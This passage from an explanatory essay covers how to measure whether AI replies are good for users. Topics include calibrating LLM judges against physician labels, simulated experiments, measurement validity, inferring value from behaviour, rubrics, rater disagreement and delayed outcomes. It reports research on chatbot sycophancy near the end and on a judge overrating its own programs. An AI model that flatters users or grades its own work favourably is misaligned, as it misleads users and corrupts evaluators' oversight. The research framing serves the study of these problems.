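The first step is calibration, which uses labelled replies to predict the physician's rating from the judge's score. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the judge's score goes up. Suppose four replies have judge's scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and physicians rate them 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The rating drops between the second and third replies, so the method replaces both ratings with their average. The calibrated scores are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and their mean equals the mean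 of the physicians' ratings. The calibration can also account for the reply's length, because LLM judges often favour long replies regardless of quality.

The second step checks the calibrated scores against the labels. Let f(Sᵢ) be the calibrated score of reply i and L the set of labelled replies. The augmented estimator is the mean calibrated score plus the mean residual:

$$\hat V_Y \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i)\;+\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in L}\big(Y_i-f^{(-i)}(S_i)\big).$$

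The residual is the label minus the calibrated score. The superscript (−i) means that the calibration for reply i was fitted without that reply's label. Otherwise the curve would be fitted to the same labels used to check it, and the residuals would look too small.

Suppose the developer calibrated the judge on last year's model and now uses it on 1,000 replies from a new one. The calibrated scores average 0.80. Physicians review 50 of the replies, and their ratings average 0.12 lower than the calibrated scores for the same replies. The estimated average for all 1,000 replies is therefore 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

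The developer could also ignore the judge and average the 50 ratings. That would be right on average too, but less precise. If the residuals are uncorrelated with the calibrated scores, the variance of the augmented estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_Y)\;\approx\;\frac{\sigma_f^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{m},$$

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the calibrated scores and σ_r that of the residuals. Suppose the physicians' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, with σ_f = 0.20 and σ_r = 0.15. The average of 50 ratings then has a standard error of 0.035, while the augmented estimate has one of 0.022. Without the judge, the developer would need about 128 reviews to do as well.

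A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the residuals measure the judge's average error. If the judge's scores were unrelated to the physicians' ratings, σ_r would be 0.25 and using the judge would not reduce the number of labels needed. However, the estimate does depend on which replies physicians label. If they reviewed only replies that users had complained about, the mean residual would measure the judge's average error only on those replies.

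### Dividing a budget between labels and scores

Let a cheap score cost c_S and a label cost c_Y. A budget B has to cover both, so B = c_S n + c_Y m. One more dollar spent on scores buys 1/c_S of them and lowers the variance by σ_f²/(c_S n²). One more dollar spent on labels lowers it by σ_r²/(c_Y m²). If one of these reductions were larger, the developer could improve the estimate by moving money towards it. At the best split they are therefore equal, which gives

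$$\frac{m}{n}\;=\;\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_f}\sqrt{\frac{c_S}{c_Y}}.$$

This is the square-root rule, which Landesberg and Narayan derive for their own method. If labels become four times as expensive relative to scores, the developer should halve the share of responses it labels. A less accurate judge has larger residuals, so the developer needs more labels. The number of labels can't exceed the number of scored responses, so if the formula gives a ratio above one, the developer should label every scored response.

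With the standard deviations above, a judge that costs $0.0065 per reply and a physician who costs $25, the rule gives a ratio of 0.75 × 0.016 = 0.012, or one label for about every 83 scores. A budget of $1,000 then buys about 3,240 scores and 39 labels and gives a standard error of 0.024, compared with 0.040 if the whole budget were spent on 40 labels. The exact ratio matters little here. Labelling 5% of replies for the same money would give a standard error of 0.025, because scores are so cheap that almost the whole budget goes to physicians at either ratio.

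The rule also provides a check on a finished study, because at the best split the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the budget. In one of Landesberg and Narayan's examples, with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, the labels caused about 90% of the variance but took about 44% of the budget. The best split would have labelled 17% of the prompts instead of 5%, but they kept 5% because it was cheap and still ranked the models well.

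If several models share one set of labels, the labels are bought only once, but each model still needs its own cheap scores. The best ratio then rises with the square root of the number of models, reaching 38% for five models in this example. This assumes that a calibration learned on one model works for the others.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan call their method Causal Judge Evaluation (CJE) and tested it on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the voting website now called LMArena. Five policies answered every prompt:

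- **Base:** Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt.
- **Clone:** the same model and prompt with a different random seed.
- **Premium:** the larger Llama 3.1 405B.
- **Changed prompt:** the base model, told to imagine parallel universes and pick the reply that would most improve the user's life.
- **Unhelpful:** a model told to confuse and mislead the user.

The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano. The expensive label, which Landesberg and Narayan call the "oracle", was a grade from GPT-5. Both models received the same instruction to rate each reply from 0 to 100 for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness.

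With labels on 5% of the base model's replies, CJE ordered 99% of pairs of policies correctly, averaged over 50 repetitions. It cost $4.05, about a fourteenth of the $55 cost of labelling everything. For a single policy, the saving was about ninefold. These figures exclude the labels needed to check the calibration on each new policy, which add 10–20% at first.

The ranking result is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the ten pairs include the deliberately unhelpful policy, which should be easy to place last. Across all the sample sizes and label shares tested, CJE ranked 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the raw judge's scores.

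Calibration made a much larger difference to the estimated values, reducing the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also fixed the confidence intervals. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, but intervals based on the raw scores never contained it.

This happens because more scores make an interval narrower without moving it towards the true average. Suppose the true average is 0.68 and the judge's average is 0.80. With 5,000 scores and a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval runs from 0.794 to 0.806, which is narrow but excludes the true average.

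Even with calibrated scores, intervals that treated the calibration curve as exact contained the true value only 15–52% of the time, because a curve fitted to a few labels is uncertain. CJE repeatedly resamples the data, refits the curve and recalculates the augmented estimate, and its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

Landesberg and Narayan also tried reweighting the base model's old responses by how likely each other policy was to produce them, instead of generating new ones. This ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The base model rarely produced the kinds of responses typical of the other policies, and the probabilities used for the weights were unreliable. Generating and scoring new responses is cheap by comparison, so they recommend it as the default.

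#### The labels came from GPT-5

No person graded the replies in the main experiment, so it doesn't show that 5% of labels would be enough to predict physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 come from the same company and followed the same instruction, so they may well share biases that a physician doesn't have. If both overrate confident replies, for example, the residuals won't show it.

In a smaller experiment with more objective labels, GPT-4o mini predicted whether computer programs written by several models would pass their unit tests, and the labels were the actual test results. Labelling 5% of the programs reduced the error by 18%, and labelling 10% reduced it by 32%. The method therefore works with labels that don't come from a language model, though the gain from the first few labels was modest.

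Landesberg and Narayan openly state the remaining assumption that, for each prompt and response, the expected value of the label Y equals W, the score that an ideal process of deliberation would give. They treat this as a question of governance outside the statistical method. The physics problems show that the assumption can fail even when the labels come from leading specialists.

### Checking the calibration on a new model

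A calibration learned on one model can be wrong for another, for example if the new model writes more confidently and the judge scores confident responses higher. Landesberg and Narayan test for this by labelling 50–200 of the new model's responses. If the old calibration still works on average, the mean residual should be close to zero. If it is further from zero than chance would explain, the developer should recalibrate on the new model or decline to report the new model's value.

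In the main experiment, only the unhelpful model failed this test, with a mean residual of −0.31, and it still ranked last. In the programming experiment, GPT-4o mini failed when it judged its own programs, which it overrated by 0.065 on average. So a judge's error can depend on whose work it judges, and a developer who uses a model to grade itself should expect this problem.

A passed test rules out only large average errors. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean of 50 has a standard error of 0.021, and the test would miss a real bias of 0.04 about half the time. With 200 labels, it would miss a bias of 0.02 about as often. Two competing models could easily differ by less than 0.02.

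The test can also miss errors that cancel. Suppose 80% of a model's users are fluent in the language they write in, and the judge underrates replies to them by 0.05 but overrates replies to everyone else by 0.20. The mean residual is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0, so the calibration passes, even though it greatly overstates how well the model serves the less fluent users. Landesberg and Narayan recommend separate tests for groups where fairness is a concern. Only about 20 of 100 labels would come from the smaller group, but that would be enough to detect an error of 0.20 easily. But the developer has to think of the group in advance and know who belongs to it.

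Dangerous replies that the judge scores highly are harder to find when they are rare. Suppose one reply in a thousand is dangerous, and the judge gives it 0.9 where a physician would give it 0. This lowers the mean residual by only 0.0009, and a random sample of 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one such reply. Landesberg and Narayan suggest sorting replies into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each, but this helps little if the dangerous replies get the same scores as the good ones. To find them, evaluators have to choose which replies to label instead of sampling at random, and then correct the estimate for that choice.

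### Simulated people in place of human experiments

An LLM can also simulate the people a reply affects. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a warmer version of the advice about the tablets makes more people call their prescriber. In an A/B test, the developer gives each version to a random half of the users and compares how many call. With simulated respondents, the developer has an LLM play thousands of patients and predict what each would do.

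Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, worked out when this gives the right answer for humans. The simulated patients don't have to behave like real ones. The developer can learn a calibration μ(X, S) from an experiment with people, where X describes the person and S is the LLM's answer for that person. The estimated effect of the warmer version is then the difference in average calibrated answers:

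$$\hat\tau \;=\; \text{mean of } \mu(X,S)\text{ with the warm version}\;-\;\text{mean of } \mu(X,S)\text{ with the plain version}.$$

This requires two assumptions:

- **Surrogacy:** among similar people with the same simulated answer, the version of the advice makes no further difference to what the real people do. The assumption fails if warmth makes real patients trust the advice but leaves the simulated answers unchanged. The calibration would then predict no effect where there is one.
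- **Comparability:** the relationship between simulated answers and human behaviour is the same in the new experiment as in the old one, and the new experiment contains similar people and answers.

Random variation in the LLM's answers also shrinks the estimated effect towards zero. In a simple linear case, the estimate is v/(v + s²/K) times the true effect. Here v is the variance of the LLM's average answers among similar people, s² is the random variance of a single answer, and K is the number of answers averaged for each simulated person. If v and s² are equal, the estimate is half the true effect with one answer per person and 91% of it with ten.

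#### A test on news headlines

Persson and colleagues tested the approach on 417 of the headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran from 2013 to 2015. In each, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. GPT-4o mini predicted how often people would click on each headline, and the researchers averaged ten predictions per headline.

| Method | Effect of a question on clicks | Share of the human effect |
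|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.116 percentage points | 100% |
| LLM predictions, uncalibrated | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

Persson and colleagues conclude that the two flexible calibration methods (the last two rows) close the gap, because their results don't differ significantly from the human effect. This conclusion is generous, since the best estimate is still about a third too small. The setting was also fairly favourable, because the calibration used human clicks from other experiments on the same website.

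#### Which assumptions can be checked

| Assumption | In past experiments with human results | For a new intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | True by design | True by design |
| Surrogacy | Data can refute it but not confirm it | Requires human results |
| Similar people and answers | Measurable | Measurable |
| Stable relationship between answers and behaviour | Testable, for example on later data | Requires human results |

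The check for surrogacy resembles the test of a calibration on a new model. Researchers fit the calibration on part of the human data, then check whether the mean residual is zero for each version in the rest. In the headline data, Persson and colleagues checked the mean residual over both versions together. The linear calibration failed, with a mean residual 3.8 standard errors from zero, and the two flexible ones passed. But a calibration can pass for every past change and fail for a new one that affects people in a way the LLM's output doesn't reflect.

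Persson and colleagues also derive a limit on the error that can arise when the old and new experiments contain different people and answers, but it is very loose. When they split the headline experiments by date, the limit was 3.30, although an effect on the click rate can't exceed 1. The actual error was at most 0.00013, about a tenth of the human effect.

They conclude that tests on simulated people are "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to justify for new interventions, where simulation would save the most. They recommend a pilot with real people when a mistake would have serious consequences. The best pilot size depends on what each participant costs, how many people the decision affects, how much a wrong decision would harm them, and how much the new intervention differs from earlier ones. The pilot's residuals can then correct the simulated result, just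 as 50 physicians' reviews corrected the judge's average from 0.80 to 0.68.

A short pilot can show whether patients call their prescriber, but not whether they are healthier a year later. Estimating their later health would require the assumptions to hold both when predicting the call from the simulated answer and when predicting health from the call.

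## Welfare is abstract: turning it into something that can be scored

Even if physicians could review every reply about the blood pressure tablets for free, the developer would still have to tell them what to grade. One physician might grade the reply's medical accuracy, and another how likely it is to change what the patient does. Both could describe their grade as "how good the reply is for the user". Collecting more grades from each would make the two averages more precise but wouldn't show which one to train on.

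### Constructs and measures

Social scientists have the same problem with ideas such as intelligence and social class, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their vocabulary into computer science. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. To operationalise a construct is to specify how to infer it from things people can observe. The simplest way is to treat one observable quantity as the construct, for example by using a person's income as their socioeconomic status. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) warns that a company that judges the quality of employees by their past salaries will count existing pay gaps as differences in quality. The ideal score W is a construct, and Y and S are two ways of operationalising it.

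A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience whose effectiveness score, calculated from students' test results, was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measure is valid to the extent that it captures the construct.

A case from American healthcare shows the difference. Some hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses, and want to enrol those who would benefit most. The software they used was designed on the assumption that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and it measured needs by the cost of care. Cost is easy to record accurately, but even accurate records would understate the needs of Black patients, who often had less access to care and so had lower costs than white patients who were equally ill.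 Jacobs and Wallach report that only 18% of the patients whom one such system selected were Black.

Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. The table below applies them to the constructs "helpful", measured by thumbs-up ratings, and "good for the user", measured by a physician's grade.

| Aspect | Question | "Helpful", from thumbs-ups | "Good for the user", from a physician's grade |
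|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Nonsense should get few thumbs-ups | Dangerous advice should get a low grade |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It leaves out whether the answer worked | It leaves out what the patient did next |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | Compare it with whether users finished their task | Compare it with a detailed case review |
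| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Flattery may raise it | Length and medical vocabulary may raise it |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that aren't part of the measure? | Users should ask the same question again less often | More patients should contact their prescriber |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what we already believe about the construct? | A working solution should beat a vague one | Advice that fits the patient should beat generic advice |
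| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Models may learn to please | Models may learn to write for physicians |

Validity is a matter of degree, and a measure can do well on some aspects of it and badly on others. Agreement between two unvalidated measures is also weak evidence of validity. For example, two LLM judges will agree if both favour long replies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to examine LLM judges.

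"Good for the user" is harder to operationalise than "helpful" because people disagree about what it means, as the theories of welfare show. Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs essentially contested. Because no single measure can capture every meaning, they ask people to state which one they are measuring. Two developers who both mean "what the user would want if informed" can test which survey question measures it better, but if one of them means health instead, they disagree about values, and a better survey won't resolve that disagreement.

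### The same behaviour fits many goals

We might avoid these choices by inferring welfare from what people do. If someone keeps using a model, it is presumably doing them some good. This approach, which economists call revealed preference, assumes that people choose what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can infer from behaviour without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

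Suppose a woman chats with a language model until two in the morning, although she has to get up at six. Here are two explanations:

| Reward for chatting | Reward for sleeping | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She always does what she wants most |
| 0 | 1 | She always does what she wants least |

Both explanations predict the same behaviour every night, so further observation can't separate them. We can construct a pair like this for any behaviour by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that every reward function fits every behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, because one such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

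The second explanation seems absurd, but the usual scientific preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule it out, because it needs only two extra minus signs and so is about as simple as the first. Other bad explanations are among the simplest available, such as that she wants nothing and just acts this way, or that she wants exactly what she does at every moment. A sensible account of a person is much more complicated because it has to include the details of their biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. The claim that sensible accounts are more complicated is a conjecture supported by examples, not a theorem, and how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to describe it.

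Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can't learn from observation alone what people want or what counts as a mistake, so we need "normative assumptions" about these. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. If the woman sets a timer to make herself stop chatting, most of us would infer that she wants to sleep. But setting the timer is also behaviour, and so is telling someone that she wants to sleep. We are assuming that the timer reflects her wishes better than the chatting does. That assumption is probably right, and a developer who relies on it should state it.

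### When people use more than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a model around an assumption of this kind. It compares an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

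In their model, a user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, such as a post or a video. If the item tempts it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues take the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The model uses four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
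- c is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the same time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still benefits from another.
- p is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self gains v − c per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. In the second, it has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs c. Therefore

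$$\text{benefit}=\frac{v-c}{1-q}-\frac{p\,c}{1-p},\qquad \text{length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't visit. The table shows four cases with v = 1.5 and c = 1.

| Content | q | p | Average length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
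| Even more tempting | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

The user gains twice as much in the second case as in the third, but the average visit length is the same, so a platform that measures only length can't tell the two apart. If the platform can change only temptation, visits are longest at the level where the user gets no benefit. The platform sees engagement rise steadily up to that level and then suddenly fall to zero, because any further increase makes the user quit.

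Temptation isn't always bad. Suppose more tempting items are also more valuable, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. The benefit rises from 2.5 to 3.5 as p increases to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.86 and visits average 10.9 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the benefit only until p reaches 0.5.

The platform in the model wants its users to benefit, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour. A developer could make the same mistake if its chatbot ends each reply with an intriguing question and it takes the longer conversations that result as a sign of success. The model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that users correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit, so their benefit never falls below zero. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep coming back to something that makes them worse off.

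### Inferring value from an anchor

Although behaviour alone can't reveal value, it can if we assume how one particular action relates to value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a method for this and tried it on Twitter. It works as follows:

1. Treat value as a hidden variable: for each item, the user either values it or doesn't.
2. Draw a network of the observed actions, showing which ones depend on value and which depend on each other. For example, people usually have to open a post before they reply to it.
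3. Choose an anchor, an action whose relation to value we assume we know. A good candidate is strong, explicit feedback, such as a button for reporting a post.
4. Specify the probability that a user who takes the anchor action values the item. For negative feedback, this is close to zero.
5. Calculate the probability that a user values an item, given everything they did with it.

The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. First, it provides information about value whatever else the user did. Second, no other action depends on it, which is reasonable if it is usually the last thing a user does. Third, once a user has taken the anchor action, the actions that led up to it provide no further information about value.

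Milli and colleagues proved that there is then only one answer consistent with the data. They describe the method as needing a single anchor, but the proof also requires the overall share of items that users value and how the actions leading to the anchor depend on value. The modeller has to supply or estimate both.

#### A small example

Suppose a chatbot has a button labelled "fewer replies like this", and users press it on 200 of 10,000 replies, or 2%. If users value half of all replies and never press the button on those, all 200 presses come from the 5,000 replies they don't value, so they press it on 4% of those.

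Users copied text from 1,000 of the replies and pressed the button on 12 of them, or 1.2%. If copying is related to the button only through value, then 1.2/4 = 30% of the copied replies were unvalued and 70% were valued. Another 1,000 replies led to an hour or more of further chat, and users pressed the button on 2.6% of them. By the same calculation, 35% of them were valued. Without asking users what they valued, we have learned that copying is a good sign and a long chat is a bad one.

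More generally, let a₁ be the rate of presses on valued replies, a₀ the rate on unvalued ones and r the rate after some action. The share of valued replies after that action is

$$\frac{a_0-r}{a_0-a_1}.$$

The anchor assumption is wrong if some presses come from people who value the reply. They might be annoyed by criticism they know is useful.

| Presses on valued replies, as a share of all presses | Copied replies valued | Replies before a long chat valued |
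|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 35% |
| 10% | 75% | 31% |
| 25% | 90% | 20% |
| 50% | No solution | No solution |
| 75% | 10% | 80% |

Small errors change the numbers but not their order. Between 30% and 70%, the formula gives impossible probabilities or none at all, so the developer would know something was wrong. But the 75% row fits the data as well as the 25% row and reverses the conclusion, because it is the same solution with "valued" and "unvalued" swapped. Reversing the signs of the woman's rewards left her behaviour unchanged in the same way. We can choose between the two rows only by relying on the assumption about the anchor.

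The error can also affect just one kind of reply. Suppose users who argue back press the button 3% of the time out of irritation, but 80% of them value the criticism. Under the original assumption, we would estimate that 25% value it. Training on this estimate would discourage the chatbot from criticising the café plan, even though most of these users value the criticism.

#### Results on Twitter

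Milli and colleagues applied the method to three days of data on notifications that Twitter's algorithms had recommended. Their anchor was a "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the notification. They also assumed that users valued half of all notifications. They compared three networks, and the table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given one action.

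| Action | All actions independent given value | Prerequisites included | "See less often" also depends on opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourited | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

The zeros in the first column replace negative probabilities, which were a sign that the network's assumptions were wrong. In the second network, most actions lowered the estimated probability that the user valued the notification. People often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, so opening it seemed to be a bad sign. The third network adds this link, and every action except opting out of notifications becomes a good sign.

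The third network also distinguished between situations that a weighted sum of actions would treat alike. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had come in through the notification on their phone's home screen (0.91), but weaker if they were already in the app (0.64) and might have stayed anyway.

These results show that the method can combine many signals into one score at scale, but they are weaker evidence that the score measures value. The researchers checked the network's results against their expectations and revised the network when they didn't match, so the final match is partly a product of the revision. To estimate how clicks depend on value, they also made the strong assumption that users never value notifications sent at random. Milli and colleagues recommend other tests, including comparing the score with surveys and checking whether more users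 complain or leave after the platform starts using the score. They also point out that an obvious anchor can be a bad one, because people favourite posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation, as well as because they like them.

### Rubrics as a definition of good

Developers can measure value with a rubric written by experts instead of inferring it from behaviour. One advantage is that anyone can read the criteria and object to them.

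HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as a set of 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The conversations cover seven themes, and the physicians wrote the criteria for grading replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the roughly 48,000 criteria fall into five categories: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, understanding of context and following instructions. GPT-4.1 grades the replies, and it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

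That agreement is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can replace a physician in applying the criteria, but it doesn't show that the criteria capture what is good for the patient. The Decoder reports that physicians' own unaided replies scored lowest, below those of the best models of 2025. The models may have written better replies, but the score may also partly measure thoroughness. A busy physician who answers in four sentences will miss many items on a long list, including some that the physician would have left out deliberately.

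OpenAI has since released two more specialised benchmarks. HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, uses real conversations between clinicians and models. At least three physicians reviewed every example, in three phases (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the latest benchmark, MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most earlier mental health evaluations concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. This is a complaint about content validity, because a model could handle every emergency well and still support someone like the grieving man poorly.

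#### What a rubric leaves out

Suppose a rubric for the tablets question gives 5 points for explaining that feeling fine can mean the tablets are working, 5 for warning against stopping suddenly and 3 for suggesting a talk with the prescriber. It takes away 8 points for saying it is safe to stop. The careful reply gets all 13 points, but so does the same advice spread over a thousand words, even if most people would stop reading before the warning. A reply that first asks about side effects gets no points for the question, so training on this rubric wouldn't encourage a model to ask it, even though the answer could matter more than anything else for someone whose tablets cause dizzy spells.

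Adding criteria for length and side effects would fix these two problems, but there will always be others that the authors didn't think of.

Adding up the points also assumes that good parts of a reply can offset harmful ones. A reply that gives the explanation, suggests the prescriber and then says it is safe to stop in the meantime scores 5 + 3 − 8 = 0, the same as a blank reply, though most physicians would consider it much worse. Jacobs and Wallach call this a question of structural validity, which is part of content validity. A similar problem arises when developers average scores across conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that average HealthBench scores doubled within a year, while worst-case performance was still about a third lower and models remained unreliable in emergencies.

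#### Learning how each judge combines the criteria

In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) used data to determine how to combine the criteria. They wrote eight questions about specific qualities of a conversation, such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality, and a ninth about whether the user would be satisfied overall. Most answers were on a scale from 1 to 4. An LLM answered each question separately, giving a probability for each possible answer. A small neural network then used all these probabilities to predict how a particular human judge would answer. The network had both shared parameters and parameters specific to each judge.

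The training data came from 250 simulated conversations about Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Three annotators from a pool of 24 professionals rated each conversation. In the final test, the annotators rated their own conversations with the systems. The typical error in predicting overall satisfaction was less than half a point, about half the error of the LLM's uncorrected ratings. Correcting the LLM's overall rating for each judge without using the other eight questions helped, but the predictions were still poor. The detailed questions are therefore useful even to someone who only wants the overall rating.

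The method predicts satisfaction, and nobody checked whether the advice solved the user's problem with Azure. A developer could change the ninth question to ask something else, such as whether the conversation left the user better off. The network would then predict each judge's opinion on that question, whatever the judge took "better off" to mean.

### When raters disagree

Hashemi and colleagues list three ways reasonable judges can differ: they may like different qualities in a text, combine those qualities differently, or use the rating scale differently. Only the last has nothing to do with what is good. None of these differences is random error, but developers often treat disagreement between raters as noise and average it away.

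A developer can measure the random part by asking the same raters again. Suppose physicians grade a reply from 1 to 10, and their grades have a variance of 4. A month later, they grade it again without seeing their first grades, and each physician's grades vary around that physician's average with a variance of 1. The remaining variance of 3 comes from lasting differences between physicians, so the average grade depends on who is on the panel. If cardiologists give the reply 8 on average and family doctors give it 5, an evenly split panel averages 6.5 and a panel with 80% cardiologists averages 7.4.

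Lasting differences need further sorting:

- **Use of the scale.** If one physician gives two replies 8 and 6, and another gives them 6 and 4, they agree about which is better and by how much. Subtracting each physician's average removes the difference. If the second physician gives them 4 and 7, they disagree about the replies themselves.
- **Facts.** The physicians may disagree because only one of them knows that a particular drug is dangerous to stop suddenly. Sharing the evidence should then bring their grades closer together.
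- **Values.** One physician may think that a good reply gets the patient to keep taking the tablets, while another thinks that it helps the patient make their own decision. They could agree on every fact and still grade the replies differently.

These categories can be hard to separate in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of survey questions changed how people assessed their own values. A rater who gives a different grade a month later may therefore have made a mistake, or may never have had a settled view.

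Majority votes and averages are reasonable ways to deal with noise, but when raters disagree about values, an average is a compromise that nobody may have chosen, and it depends on which raters the developer happened to hire. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such differences openly, because presenting them as technical questions makes them less accessible to the people the system affects. Predicting each judge separately, as Hashemi and colleagues do, at least keeps the disagreement visible. Suppose half the raters mark a reply down for mentioning paid help that the carer didn't ask about, and the other half mark it up. With separate predictions, the developer can see both views of what is good for her, which an average grade of 5 would hide.

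## The outcomes come late: predicting them from early signals

A user can rate a reply about blood pressure tablets within seconds, but the reply's effect on that person's health may take months or years to appear. A developer who wants to train on the later effect has to wait for it or predict it from earlier signals.

### What delay does to training

In reinforcement learning, the model has to receive scores for one batch of responses before it writes the next. If the score were each person's blood pressure six months later, a run of 460 steps would take 230 years. If a developer instead collected outcomes once and trained on them afterwards, it would probably have replaced the model by then, and the outcomes would describe replies the new model rarely gives.

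Outcome data also comes from few people. Most users won't answer a follow-up survey, and those who do may not be typical. For example, people harmed by bad advice may have already stopped using the chatbot.

Even a complete set of outcomes wouldn't show which replies caused them, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, contrast clicks with subscription renewals. A video platform can attribute a click to the list of recommendations on the screen, but a monthly renewal follows many such lists. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 200 replies in a month, and the developer gives every reply the same score, based on how that person is doing at the end. Better replies will get slightly higher scores on average. But each score also reflects the other 199 replies and everything else that happened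 that month, and the effect of one reply is tiny by comparison.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or the new version of a model. This avoids part of this problem, because the test estimates the effect of the whole version without crediting individual replies. But detecting a small effect takes many people. Suppose the new version raises immediate ratings by 0.2 standard deviations and health six months later by 0.02. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the test would need about 390 people per group for the ratings and about 39,000 for health. Developers would then know which version is better, but they still wouldn't know which replies to make more likely.

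Early signals are therefore very attractive, and they would be good enough if they reliably pointed in the same direction as the later outcome.

### Evidence that early approval can mislead

The clearest experimental evidence concerns sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it is. On general requests for advice, 11 models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

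They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. A random half got a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the other half got one that didn't. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version on 7-point scales.

| Measure | Effect | 95% interval |
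|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

A developer who trained on rated quality or return visits would choose the sycophantic version. The other two experiments used written scenarios in which most people thought the protagonist was wrong, and the effects on belief and willingness to repair were larger. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less, but didn't reduce its influence.

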